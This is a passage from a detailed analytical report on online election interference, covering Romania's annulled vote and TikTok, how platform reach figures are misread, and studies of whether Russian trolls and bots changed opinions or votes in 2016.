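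The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, examined the general issue in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). It accepted that courts may annul an election as a last resort if irregularities may have affected the outcome, and that these can include online campaigning and hidden funding. But it wanted clear rules to limit a court's power to act on its own initiative. It also warned that violations on social media are particularly hard to prove, so a court must set out the facts and its reasons precisely and must not rely on classified intelligence alone.

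APADOR-CH, a Romanian human rights group, took the report to mean that the annulment had violated several democratic standards. The Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards* (2025) makes clear that the commission did not examine the facts of the Romanian case. Iohannis had declassified the notes, so the judges did not rely entirely on secret documents, but the public still could not check the data behind them. "May have affected the outcome" is a lower standard than proof that the campaign decided the result. The ruling may meet that standard, but its reasoning is much less precise than the commission recommended.

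The European Court of Human Rights refused Georgescu's request to suspend the annulment while it considered his complaint. The court grants such requests only to prevent irreparable harm, so its refusal was not a judgement on the evidence.

### The criminal cases

The prosecution most closely tied to the online campaign is Peșchir's. The authorities detained him in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters through his TikTok payments.

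Georgescu's main trial concerns an alleged attempt to overthrow the constitutional order after the annulment. His co-defendants are Horațiu Potra, a mercenary leader, and 20 others. The High Court cleared the case for trial on 6 August 2026 (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania’s High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The Bucharest Court of Appeal opened the trial on 9 September but immediately postponed it until a hearing on 27 October.

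In a separate case that does not concern the TikTok accounts, prosecutors accuse Georgescu and two other men of defrauding a businessman of €1.1 million. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. On 29 September, an appeals court ordered him detained for 30 days, according to the Associated Press's *Romanian appeals court orders pro-Russian figure detained for 30 days* (2026). On 28 October, judges extended his detention by another 30 days.

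### TikTok and the European Commission

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited "serious indications" of foreign interference, according to Fortune (2024). The Commission has to decide whether TikTok took adequate precautions, and it can do so without establishing who ran the accounts or how many votes they changed.

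Nearly two years later, the Commission had not reached a decision. On 8 October 2026 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was still requesting information and evidence from TikTok, and that other European elections might provide more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). TikTok could face a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In November, in a matter separate from the Romanian election, the Commission told TikTok to change its recommendation feed because of a harmful "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

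## How many voters the accounts reach

The Romanian authorities had figures for accounts, followers and payments, but none of these is a count of the voters who saw the campaign for Georgescu. Outsiders seldom know how many voters an operation reached, so they report whichever number is available, and readers easily mistake it for the size of the audience.

### What the numbers count

Imagine that a hired firm runs 50 false accounts during a city's mayoral election, with these results:

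| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Accounts | 50 |
| Posts | 2,000 |
| Followers of all the accounts, added up | 40,000 |
| Views | 90,000 |
| Engagement (likes, comments and reposts) | 1,200 |
| Distinct people who saw at least one post | 9,000 |
| Distinct people who saw at least one post and can vote in the city | 3,000 |

A newspaper could truthfully report 40,000 followers or 90,000 views even if only 3,000 voters saw any of the posts. The follower total measures potential exposure. It counts someone five times if they follow five of the accounts, and it includes people who never opened the app during the campaign. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* uses this kind of measure when it calls the combined follower reach of a small number of bots "extensive".

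A view is counted each time a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can account for many views. If 9,000 people generate 90,000 views and 90 of them (1 per cent) account for half, those 90 average 500 views each and everyone else about five. Engagement is usually much lower than the number of people reached, because most people scroll past without reacting, but an operator can raise it by having its accounts like one another's posts.

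People may also have followed an account for unrelated content. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes an account that looks like a blog about Philippine culture, has over 200,000 followers and now posts divisive material about the United States. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or bought it. Few of the people who followed it for Philippine culture are likely to vote in American elections.

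The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of their audience. On 14 October 2026 X announced that it had blocked 13,000 accounts linked to Iranian, Russian and Chinese operations, Antipov reported. That figure reflects how many accounts the operators created and how many of them X found. In the same weeks Alethea, a company that tracks online propaganda, found that none of the Doppelganger posts it had identified drew many views or interactions. Its founder, Lisa Kaplan, still thought the messages had probably reached an audience. She may be right, but she inferred this from the number of posts and comments.

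### Facebook's 126 million

The most quoted figure about the 2016 election comes from Facebook's testimony to the US Senate in autumn 2017. Facebook estimated that about 126 million people "may have been served" a story from the Internet Research Agency's pages, according to PYMNTS's *Russian Fake News Seen By 126M Americans On Facebook*. About 29 million of them had received some of the 80,000 posts directly from the agency's 120 pages. Facebook estimated that the other 97 million or so might have received a post because a friend had shared, liked or commented on it.

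"Served" means that Facebook placed the story in someone's feed, though the person may not have scrolled down to it. Press reports soon used looser wording. A Washington Post passage reproduced by beSpacific refers to users who "may have seen" the content, and the PYMNTS headline omits "may".

Facebook's figure of 126 million people covers posts from January 2015 to August 2017, including nearly ten months after the vote. It counts someone who received a single post in June 2017. Comparing it with the roughly 137 million Americans who voted therefore does not show that nine in ten of them saw Russian propaganda before the election.

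Facebook also testified that the agency's stories made up 0.004 per cent of the content in people's News Feeds, or one item in 25,000. That share is compatible with a reach of 126 million people because the feeds contained so many posts. Facebook told the Senate Intelligence Committee in writing that people in the United States had seen 11.1 trillion posts from pages between 2015 and 2017. If the agency's stories made up 0.004 per cent of those alone, they were seen about 440 million times, or 3.5 times for each of the 126 million people. The true average was probably higher, because feeds also contain posts by friends, but it was spread over more than two and a half years.

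In April 2017, before it disclosed the agency's pages, Facebook called the reach of known operations "statistically very small" compared with overall political engagement. emptywheel's *Kushner's Digital Armies and Facebook's .1%* quotes the passage. Critics could fairly say that this played down the problem, because a tiny share of activity on Facebook can still reach a great many people. An account of reach therefore needs both the share and the number of people.

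### Twitter's 288 million

Twitter testified at the same hearings that 36,746 automated accounts linked to Russia had posted about 1.4 million tweets on the election between 1 September and 15 November 2016, and that these tweets had received about 288 million views. Twitter counted an account as linked to Russia if it showed even one sign of a connection, such as a Russian email address or a display name in Cyrillic letters, so some of the accounts must have belonged to people with no link to the Russian government. Twitter eventually attributed 3,814 accounts to the Internet Research Agency, about a tenth as many.

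The 288 million views must include many repeat views by the same users, since Twitter had fewer than 70 million monthly users in the United States. The total could reflect heavy exposure for a small group, such as a million people who each saw about four of the tweets a day, or very little exposure for a large one, such as 50 million people who each saw about six over the whole period. The total does not show which is closer to the truth, and some of the views may have come from other bots.

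In January 2018, Twitter notified about 1.4 million users who it believed might have been in contact with one of the agency's 3,814 accounts, according to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020). This figure matches the number of automated tweets only by coincidence. The 288 million views relate to a different set of accounts, so dividing them by the 1.4 million people would give a meaningless average.

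### Counting the people who saw the posts

*How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a much better measurement for the 2020 election, using Meta's records of which posts appeared on whose screens. It covers 49 networks that Meta had removed for hiding who ran them and that had posted about American politics between June 2020 and February 2021. Thirteen had political or strategic aims, and the other 36 tried to make money, usually by luring readers to websites with advertising.

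At least 36.8 million adults on Facebook, or 14.6 per cent of its active adult users in the United States, saw a post from one of the networks. On Instagram the figure was 3 million, or 1.9 per cent. The Facebook posts had 175 million views, an average of 4.8 per viewer, but 1 per cent of all active users accounted for 55 per cent of those views. Among survey participants who saw any of this material in the 41 days before the election, it made up on average 0.3 per cent of the political content they saw on Facebook.

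The networks differed enormously in reach, as these seven show:

| Network | Run from | Facebook users who saw its posts |
|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge | United States | 13.4 million |
| Operators of a hijacked comedy page | Kosovo | 10.5 million |
| Truthmedia | About a dozen countries | 2.0 million |
| Roger Stone and associates | United States | 224,000 |
| "Naval Gazing" | China | 136,000 |
| "PeaceData", by the Internet Research Agency | Russia | 15,500 |
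| Russian military | Russia | 2,000 |

Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA, posed as ordinary Americans. Its network reached nearly a thousand times as many Facebook users as the Russian operation PeaceData. Meta may have removed the Russian accounts earlier in the campaign, so the difference does not prove that the Russian operators were less skilful.

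Rally Forge's accounts reached 1.3 million people directly, while about 13 million saw one of its posts because an unconnected user had reshared it. Across all the networks, 5.7 per cent of the people who saw a post on Facebook reshared one. Those reshares account for most of the audience, so counting the false accounts' followers would have missed most of the people reached.

Appel and colleagues treat their totals as minimums, because Meta had not caught every network and had not kept all the data. The totals also leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. But Meta counted a view when a post stayed on screen for more than a quarter of a second, which is too short to read most posts. The team could not check Meta's records independently, and some of its members worked for the company.

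The earlier figure of 126 million is an estimate of how many people one Russian organisation's posts might have reached over 32 months. The later figure of 37 million is a count of people who saw posts from 49 networks within eight months, so the drop is not evidence of progress.

### Registered voters and foreign accounts

Facebook's users include many people who do not vote. In *Who is falling for foreign influence?*, Kokavka and Grinberg (2026) instead studied 664,744 registered voters who were at least minimally active on Twitter between August and November 2020. They drew these voters from a panel of people whose full name and location in public voter records uniquely matched a Twitter profile. The records also gave each person's age, sex, race and party.

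They then checked which of these voters followed any of 84,385 accounts that Twitter had tied to covert state operations. Removed accounts disappear from Twitter, so Kokavka and Grinberg used lists of who followed whom from December 2017, July 2020 and April 2021. They found that 3.8 per cent of the voters, about 25,000 people, had followed at least one of the accounts.

The pair combined these lists with a 10 per cent sample of all tweets to estimate what reached people through the accounts they followed. One per cent of the voters received 73.2 per cent of the operations' political content. Exposure to the Russian campaign of 2016 was about as concentrated. Eady and colleagues found that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposures in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023).

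As on Facebook, most of the material arrived second-hand. Other voters in the panel had passed on 95.9 per cent of what reached people. Even the typical voter who followed a state-linked account received more than 99 per cent of such content through somebody else. A third of the mentions in the operators' tweets were of politicians, and another 40 per cent were of other accounts in state operations. But politicians and journalists passed on little of what voters received.

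The followers were older than other voters, with an average age of 48.9 against 41.4, and more of them were women (56.5 per cent against 49.6). They also tweeted more and followed many accounts. The number of accounts they followed weakens any conclusion about their sympathies, because a person who follows 5,000 accounts is more likely than one who follows 50 to have picked up a false one by accident.

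Republicans were less likely than others to follow the Twitter accounts, whereas Appel and colleagues found that the Facebook networks reached a disproportionately conservative audience. This may be because the Twitter accounts that American voters followed came largely from Iran, China and Turkey, while the largest political network on Facebook promoted an American conservative cause. Over a quarter of the followed Twitter accounts claimed to be in the United States, and nearly half gave no location. The followed accounts posted mostly about American politics, lifestyle and well-being, while similar accounts that no voter in the panel followed posted more about foreign affairs, such as Iran or the Israeli–Palestinian conflict.

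In the weeks of the 2020 election, only 0.02 per cent of the voters, about 130 people, were following a state-linked account that was still active. Kokavka and Grinberg attribute the decline to Twitter's removal of such accounts, which must have played a large part. But the fall from 3.8 to 0.02 per cent overstates the change, because the 3.8 per cent covers several years and the 0.02 per cent only a few weeks. Both figures also leave out any account that Twitter never identified.

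Kokavka and Grinberg warn that the content available to a voter is not the same as what the voter saw, because Twitter's ranking could hide a tweet from a follower or show it to someone who didn't follow the account. Their data end in 2021, and X has since become more permissive, so the 2020 figure is a poor forecast for later elections.

### Were bots at the centre of the Catalan debate?

Some researchers measure how prominent bots are in a debate instead of how many people saw them. The best-known dispute concerns Catalonia, whose government held an independence referendum on 1 October 2017 despite Spanish court orders against it. Police used force to stop the voting.

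For *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems*, Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) collected about 3.6 million tweets from the days around the vote. Their classifier used ten profile features and labelled nearly one in three users a bot. These accounts sent 23.6 per cent of the posts and 38.8 per cent of the replies.

The team then used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, to measure how central each account was. An account scores highly if many others interact with it, especially others that score highly themselves. On average, humans scored 1.8 times as high as bots. However, the bots mostly interacted with the best-connected humans, and among supporters of independence they promoted angry and frightening material. Stella and colleagues concluded that bots could influence the debate from its edges and worsen the conflict.

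One of the three, Manlio De Domenico, later re-examined the referendum and was more sceptical of the bots' influence. González-Bailón and De Domenico (2021), in *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events*, also studied France's Yellow Vest protests of 2018. They separated accounts that behaved like bots into verified accounts, which belonged to news organisations, journalists and public figures, and unverified ones. The verified group made up less than 1 per cent of all accounts and the unverified group about 40 per cent. They called only the unverified accounts bots.

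In both countries, users retweeted the verified accounts far more often than chance would predict. The unverified bots were only slightly more central than ordinary people. Bots also did not explain why some news outlets were more prominent on Twitter than on the web, since the outlets that many bots retweeted were also retweeted by many humans. Only 31 per cent of Spain's online population visited Twitter during the period, so even if bots had completely controlled the debate on Twitter, their posts would not have directly reached most voters.

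In both studies, bots were less prominent than the leading human voices. The studies differ mainly on whether targeting those voices gives bots influence. Retweets made up 74 per cent of the bots' interactions with humans. A retweet of a famous politician shows the message to the retweeter's own followers, and the politician may never notice it. Ordinary users also retweet famous people most. When Stella and colleagues shuffled the links at random, the bots' preference for well-connected accounts disappeared. This rules out chance, but the result would be the same if many of the "bots" were people with ordinary habits.

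Some of the accounts counted as bots may be people, since classifiers often confuse the two. In tests on labelled data, Stella and colleagues' classifier caught 99 per cent of bots and wrongly flagged about 12 per cent of humans. Correcting for those rates lowers the share of bots from 33 to 24 per cent. González-Bailón and De Domenico, who also used a classifier, caution that such tools may perform worse on unfamiliar data. If Stella and colleagues' classifier instead wrongly flagged 30 per cent of people in the Catalan debate, the true share of bots would be about 4 per cent.

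The strongest evidence for the 2018 account is that some hostile associations between hashtags, such as those around a Catalan phrase meaning "they are beasts", came only from accounts labelled as bots. Random mislabelling would be unlikely to produce that pattern. But when the team read 2,413 tweets by hand, they found that the bots had mainly promoted news headlines from prominent accounts, and headlines on a day of police violence would be alarming whoever shared them.

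*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, repeats the view that bots exert indirect influence from the periphery. It also reports that bots directed 19 per cent of interactions at humans, while humans directed 3 per cent at bots. People therefore rarely reacted to the bots, though many may have read their posts.

Neither study tested whether bots can push a hashtag into the trending list or mislead the ranking software, and González-Bailón said in Annenberg School for Communication's *Twitter Bots May Not Be as Influential as You Think* that they might be more effective there. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022), a study of Chile's referendum on replacing its constitution, found few bots under strict criteria, and they posted much the same things as other users. But some communities consisted mostly of bots, particularly on the side that opposed a new constitution,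 and received many links from the rest of the network. An average over all bots, like those in the Catalan studies, would hide any influence from a few well-placed groups like these.

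## Whether exposure changes opinions and votes

Knowing how many voters saw a troll's posts does not show whether any changed their minds. Much of the research on that question concerns the 2016 American election, because Twitter later released the Internet Research Agency's tweets. The conclusions range from Russian efforts having probably decided the outcome to their having no detectable effect.

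### The argument from a narrow margin

Trump won the Electoral College by about 78,000 votes across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. James Clapper, a former US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in 2018 that he had "no doubt" Russia had influenced more votes than that, according to BloombergQuint's *Yes, Russian Election Sabotage Helped Trump Win* (2018).

Jamieson (2018) argued in *Cyberwar* that Russia had unbalanced the messages reaching voters, through its trolls on social media and through its hackers, who stole Democratic emails that reporters then covered. If voters hear much more from one side than from the other, some of those without firm views may drift towards that side. Jamieson drew on the troll posts, press coverage of the hacked material, half a century of research on media effects, and survey data from around the three autumn debates, which showed support for Clinton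 falling late in the campaign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, remarks such as Clinton's telling Goldman Sachs that "what you do is really important" had convinced voters that she was two-faced, and the trolls amplified that message.

This argument requires only a small effect, which makes it hard to dismiss. But it assumes that Clinton's support would have held up without the Russian efforts, and other events in the same weeks could also have reduced it. On 28 October, for example, the FBI director announced that agents had found more emails that might be relevant to their investigation of Clinton. Jamieson herself claimed only a probability, and *In ‘Cyberwar,’ Jamieson Argues Russians Helped Secure Trump’s Victory*, published by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which she directs, describes her conclusion as "likely".

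### Retweets and the polls

Ruck (2019), in *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls*, compared how often people retweeted or liked the agency's tweets with how the candidates stood in the polls. The method, vector autoregression, predicts each series of numbers from the earlier values of both. In its simplest form, the equation for Trump's polls is

polls this week = a + b × (polls last week) + c × (retweets last week) + error

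Ruck's team at the University of Tennessee found that, even after allowing for the previous week's polls, the previous week's retweets helped to predict Trump's poll numbers but not Clinton's. According to the main estimate, quoted in the Washington Post, 25,000 more retweets a week, or about ten more per tweet, predicted a rise of about one per cent in Trump's poll numbers.

The retweets can be credited with the rise in Trump's poll numbers only if nothing else drove both. Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Study Suggests Russian Trolls Impacted Election* (2019), cautioned that a Trump talking point could have produced both a viral tweet and a better poll. Reason's *No, Russian Bots Didn't Cause Trump's Poll Numbers To Increase 1 Percent* (2019) argued that the numbers fit a more ordinary explanation, in which pro-Trump posts got more attention as Trump gained Republican support.

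The one-week lag does not settle whether the trolls changed opinions. People retweet within hours of an event, but pollsters need days to interview voters, and polling averages include older polls. A popular Trump speech could therefore show up in the retweets first and in the polls a week later, even if the trolls persuaded nobody.

The estimate's size is also a reason to doubt it. One per cent of the 137 million people who voted is about 1.4 million, so each extra retweet would have to account for about 55 voters. If a retweet appeared in 500 people's feeds, one in nine of them would have had to change their mind.

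### Bots in the Brexit and Trump votes

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, studied 2.7 million tweets that clearly took a side on Britain's EU referendum and 7.2 million that did so on the American election. They counted posts by bots and by people in ten-minute intervals and estimated how many human posts followed each bot post. About two posts by human Leave supporters followed each new pro-Leave bot post, and the response faded within a few hours. For Remain the figure was about 0.7. In both countries people responded much less to the other side's bots. The results barely changed after controlling for the volume of mainstream news at the time.

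The team identified bots by their activity, such as ten tweets in a day or five between midnight and 6 a.m., but these rules also flag keen campaigners. If many of the "bots" were people, the study shows supporters of one side responding to each other.

The team also looked for people whom bots had persuaded. They counted an active user as switching sides if the user posted for one side, retweeted a bot from the other, and then posted for the bot's side. About 10 per cent of active users in the Brexit sample and 6 per cent in the American one did this at least once. Some may have changed their minds before they retweeted the bot. Others may never have changed their minds, because the team sorted tweets by hashtag and people also use their opponents' hashtags to mock them.

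None of this measures votes, but a 2018 working paper by the same three economists did estimate the effect on them. The National reported its estimates that bots might have added 1.76 percentage points to Leave's share and might explain 3.23 points of Trump's. Even if the British estimate is correct, Leave would still have won without the bots, with about 50.1 per cent of the vote instead of 51.9.

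The vote figures came from correlations between Twitter traffic and votes. These correlations would exist even if tweets had no influence, because people who favour a candidate tweet their support and also vote for that candidate. In the published version, Gorodnichenko and colleagues moved the figures to an appendix and dropped the claim about votes from the abstract. They wrote that they could not determine causal effects "beyond reasonable doubt" with observational data.

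### What happened on Russian holidays

In *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, Almond, Du and Vogel (2022) avoided the problem of common causes by studying Russian public holidays, when trolls posted less for reasons unrelated to American politics. They used 2.9 million English-language tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, and excluded New Year's Day because Americans celebrate it too. On the other Russian holidays, trolling fell by 35 per cent.

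One study examined prices around 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016 on PredictIt, an American betting market where the price of a bet implies a candidate's probability of winning. On Russian holidays, when trolling fell by a third, the implied probability of a Republican victory was about 0.9 percentage points lower, and the probability of a Democratic victory rose by about the same amount. American holidays made no difference. Extrapolating to no trolling at all gives a shift of about three points.

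The result is causal if Russian holidays affect American betting odds only through Russian interference. Almond and colleagues think other routes are implausible, partly because only American citizens can bet on PredictIt. They chose not to calculate an effect per tweet, because the agency's staff presumably also posted less on Facebook and Instagram on those holidays, and any trolls Twitter had missed were presumably less active too.

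With only fifteen holidays, coincidences can easily affect the average. In 2016, Defender of the Fatherland Day coincided with the Nevada Republican caucuses, Women's Day with the Michigan primaries, and Russia Day with the Orlando nightclub shooting. The drop in troll activity also looks small relative to the effect, since the trolls posted only about 200 fewer tweets on a holiday than on the surrounding days.

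The timing is even harder to explain, because the Republican price was lowest on the holiday itself and then recovered. A betting price forecasts the final result, so a day without trolls should lower it permanently if Trump lost votes as a result, and should not change it otherwise. A one-day dip fits better with traders reacting to what they had read that morning, or with chance. Almond and colleagues found no effect on the odds for the 2020 election, although they could test only eight holidays very early in that campaign. They also found no effect on the general mood of English-language tweets.

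### Following the same voters through the campaign

In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady and colleagues studied 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them three times between April and the end of October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts published in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, and identified those that came from the Internet Research Agency.

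The respondents' feeds contained about 680,000 Russian posts. One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70 per cent of the posts, or roughly 140 a day each. The top 10 per cent received 98 per cent, and the remaining respondents averaged about ten posts each over the eight months. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of the posts were arriving as retweets by ordinary accounts.

In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was busiest, the average respondent's feed had about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. The trolls are therefore unlikely to have changed much of what most Twitter users read, whatever effect the hackers had on the news.

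The posts also went mainly to strong Republicans, who needed no persuading and received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues checked whether strong Democrats were also heavily exposed, since this might have pushed them towards a third party or not voting, but found no sign that they were.

The researchers compared each person's change in opinion between April and October with the number of Russian posts in that person's feed. Because this compares people with their earlier selves, fixed traits such as age or upbringing cannot explain a difference. The surveys covered eight issues, including a wall on the Mexican border and tariffs on China, as well as how liberal or conservative people considered themselves and how far apart they thought the candidates were. Two of the 36 estimates were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce,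 and neither suggested that the posts had made people see the candidates as further apart.

To measure changes in votes, the researchers scored each respondent +1 for moving from Clinton to Trump, −1 for the reverse and 0 for no change. They then simulated the same electorate without the Russian posts. The posts changed Trump's vote by an estimated −0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Two other measures each gave −0.4. One used respondents' ranking of the candidates in the last survey, and the other also counted third-party votes and abstentions.

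### What a null result rules out

A small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect, so Eady and colleagues used equivalence testing. In this method, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, then runs one test to see whether the data rule out a positive effect at least that large and another to see whether they rule out a negative one. If the data rule out both, the researcher concludes that any effect is too small to matter. In practice, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between the positive and negative limits.

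If the smallest effect that matters is one percentage point of Trump's vote, the interval from −1.15 to 0.78 rules out a gain of that size but not a loss of that size. By this standard, the study shows that the Russian posts did not help Trump much, but not that they had no effect.

On the issue questions, Eady and colleagues could reject effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations for all but one of 18 outcomes. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect. But the limit is generous here, because they cite a large field experiment in which televised issue advertisements changed opinions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The Russian posts could have had ten times the effect of those advertisements and still fallen within the limit.

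The scoring of votes could also have biased the result, because a respondent who already preferred Trump in April could score only 0 or −1, and these respondents saw most of the Russian posts. Some would have stopped preferring Trump for reasons unrelated to the posts, which would make the posts look useless or harmful to him. The researchers got essentially the same result when they accounted for each person's preference in April, so the scoring probably does not explain the finding.

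### A smaller study a year later

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact...*, used surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats from October and November 2017. Twitter gave them a confidential list of the agency's accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed one, or had a friend who mentioned one. They measured six outcomes, including dislike of the other party, opinions on policy and the number of political accounts a person followed. Contact with the trolls made no significant difference to any of the six.

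The main analysis compared 44 people who first had contact with a troll between the two surveys with 1,106 people who had none. A simple comparison of groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, far larger than the effects campaign messages usually have. The researchers therefore extended the period to cover February 2016 to April 2018, when 213 people had contact, 67 of them at least three times. They still found no effect, but for this period they could measure only how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

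Bail and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the trolls affected the 2016 election, because their surveys came a year later, after Twitter had cut the number of active troll accounts from about 300 a day to 100. Like Eady and colleagues, they found that the people most likely to encounter trolls were heavy users with a strong interest in politics who mostly followed their own side. Even among people who had contact with trolls, the trolls accounted for only 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

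*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (Dutta, Hanscom and colleagues, 2020) did report changes in how often users tweeted, and in the tone of their tweets, in the year after an Internet Research Agency account first contacted them. The researchers described these as correlations. The trolls did not choose whom to contact at random, and may have picked people who were already becoming more active.

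### How much campaigns persuade anyone

Randomised trials of ordinary campaigns, which have professional staff and know the country, help to show how large an effect from trolls would be plausible. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found an average effect of zero, according to Bail and colleagues' summary. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on political advertisements and estimated a change of 0.7 points in vote choice, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

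Bail and colleagues expect foreign trolls to do worse than American campaigns, because trolls write in a second language and anonymous strangers are not very credible. But trolls could also do better, because voters discount a party's advertisement when they know who paid for it, but may not discount a post from someone who seems to be an ordinary Tennessee Republican. No field experiment has compared trolls with campaigns.

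Sustained exposure can affect votes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite research showing that the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share, and that subscriptions to a Washington newspaper increased support for Democratic candidates. But a television channel or a daily newspaper supplies far more material than the ten or so Russian posts that reached a typical Twitter user in 2016.

Laboratory experiments find effects more readily. *Responses to digital disinformation as part of hybrid threats*, a systematic review, describes work by Emily Thorson showing that a false claim can still affect people's attitudes after they accept that it is false. In another experiment, with 233 French students, a fake news article changed how fast participants tapped a key. Voters can ignore a post, unlike participants who are given it to read, and a change in tapping speed does not show that someone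 would vote differently. None of this research covers conversations with chatbots, which can adapt their arguments to each person.

### What the Twitter studies leave out

The trolls also worked on Facebook and Instagram, where Eady and colleagues had no data. About 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter in 2016, and the agency ran its large groups and promoted its rallies there. The study also does not cover the hacked emails, which are a large part of Jamieson's argument, so she could be right about the emails even if the tweets had no effect.

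Even on Twitter, the researchers could measure only potential exposure. Some people with hundreds of Russian posts in their feeds will have read none of them. This kind of measurement error usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

Other people saw or heard the trolls' messages without any Russian post appearing in their feeds. Tech Policy Press notes, citing the Mueller report, that members of the Trump campaign reposted the agency's content and American media quoted its tweets. A voter who heard such a quotation on television would count as unexposed, which again makes the exposed and unexposed groups look more alike. The trolls may also have influenced which subjects journalists covered.

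The study did not randomly assign exposure to the posts, so its estimates could be biased in either direction. Someone drifting towards Trump might have started following more conservative accounts and so received more Russian posts, which would make the trolls look effective even if they were not. Eady and colleagues say their estimates "cannot be confidently said to be causal".

The sample is also too small to show what happened in particular groups, such as African Americans, whom the agency targeted most. A representative sample of 1,496 adults includes fewer than 200 African Americans, too few to detect a fall in turnout of one or two percentage points.

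### A small effect in a very close race

To judge whether the effect could have decided the 2016 election, Eady and colleagues compare their estimate with Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points. They call this his narrowest margin, but Michigan (0.23) and Pennsylvania (0.72) were closer. Wisconsin is still the right comparison because Clinton needed all three states to win.

A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one. The trolls would therefore have had to move about 0.385 per cent of Wisconsin's voters, or one in 260. If they reached only some of the voters, the effect on those people would have had to be larger:

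needed effect = 0.385 / share of voters reached

| People reached | Share of adults | Net share of them who had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| All Twitter users | 21% | 1.8% |
| Everyone to whom Facebook may have served a Russian story | 51% | 0.75% |
| Half of those Facebook users | 26% | 1.5% |

The table assumes that Wisconsin's voters used the two platforms as much as American adults did. In the survey's interval, the effect most favourable to Trump is 0.78 points among Twitter users, less than half of the 1.8 points needed in the first row. Unless the estimate is badly biased, the tweets alone did not decide Wisconsin.

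On Facebook, the trolls would have come close to deciding the state if everyone in the company's figure of 126 million had read a Russian story before the vote and each story had persuaded as well as a professional advertisement. Experiments estimated the effect of political advertisements at about 0.75 points. A survey like the one on Twitter would probably have missed an effect that small, since it would need about 7,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting it. But the assumptions about Facebook are very generous, because the company's figure includes people who never saw a story or received one only after the vote. If only half of the 126 million saw a story in time, each story would have had to be twice as persuasive as an advertisement to have the same effect.

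This arithmetic shows how large an effect would have needed to be, but does not measure the actual effect. By the same reasoning, anything that moved one Wisconsin voter in 260 would be decisive, including the FBI director's announcement or Clinton's decision not to visit the state during the general election campaign. Clapper's argument also lacks a measurement of the effect. The margin of 78,000 votes is small compared with the number of people the trolls reached, but he had no measurement of how many of them changed their vote.

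The interval for Trump's vote extends further below zero than above it, so the estimate gives no more reason to suspect an undetected gain for him than an undetected loss. The experiments on campaigning suggest that any effect was probably close to zero.

### What an adequate test would need

In a 2019 article in *Science*, Sinan Aral and Dean Eckles proposed four steps for measuring such manipulation. Researchers would record who was exposed to which messages, link those records to voting data, estimate how much the messages changed behaviour, and assess whether the changes could have altered the result. No study of the 2016 trolls has completed all four steps.

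Platforms hold the records needed to measure exposure, as Meta's data on the 2020 election showed. Public voter files could be used to link exposure to voting, as Bail and colleagues suggest. But the files show only whether a person voted, so researchers would still have to ask people how they voted.

The change in behaviour is the hardest thing to estimate, because researchers need exposure that does not depend on people's politics. Bail and colleagues think the most valid design would be to send troll-style messages to randomly chosen users, but call this highly unethical. Gorodnichenko and colleagues want randomised trials run with the platforms' help. A platform might, for example, hide a suspected network's posts from a random half of users while it investigates, although it would knowingly be showing them to the other half. Almond and colleagues suggest looking for more natural experiments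 like the Russian holidays, using hourly data.

To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a half-point effect of exposure on a vote split about evenly between two candidates, researchers would need roughly 16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.005², or 160,000 people in each group. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce that number considerably, but the test would still need far more than the 1,496 people in the best study of the 2016 election. To judge whether exposure changed the election result, researchers would also need separate estimates for the closest states, since a national average can hide an effect in a state such as Wisconsin.

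## Effects on what people talk about and whom they trust

The studies of Twitter users mostly compared people who had received the trolls' posts with people who had not. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, who run the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, think such comparisons can miss what an operation achieves. In their view, many Russian operations now try to change what people discuss, which can affect people who never saw the original posts.

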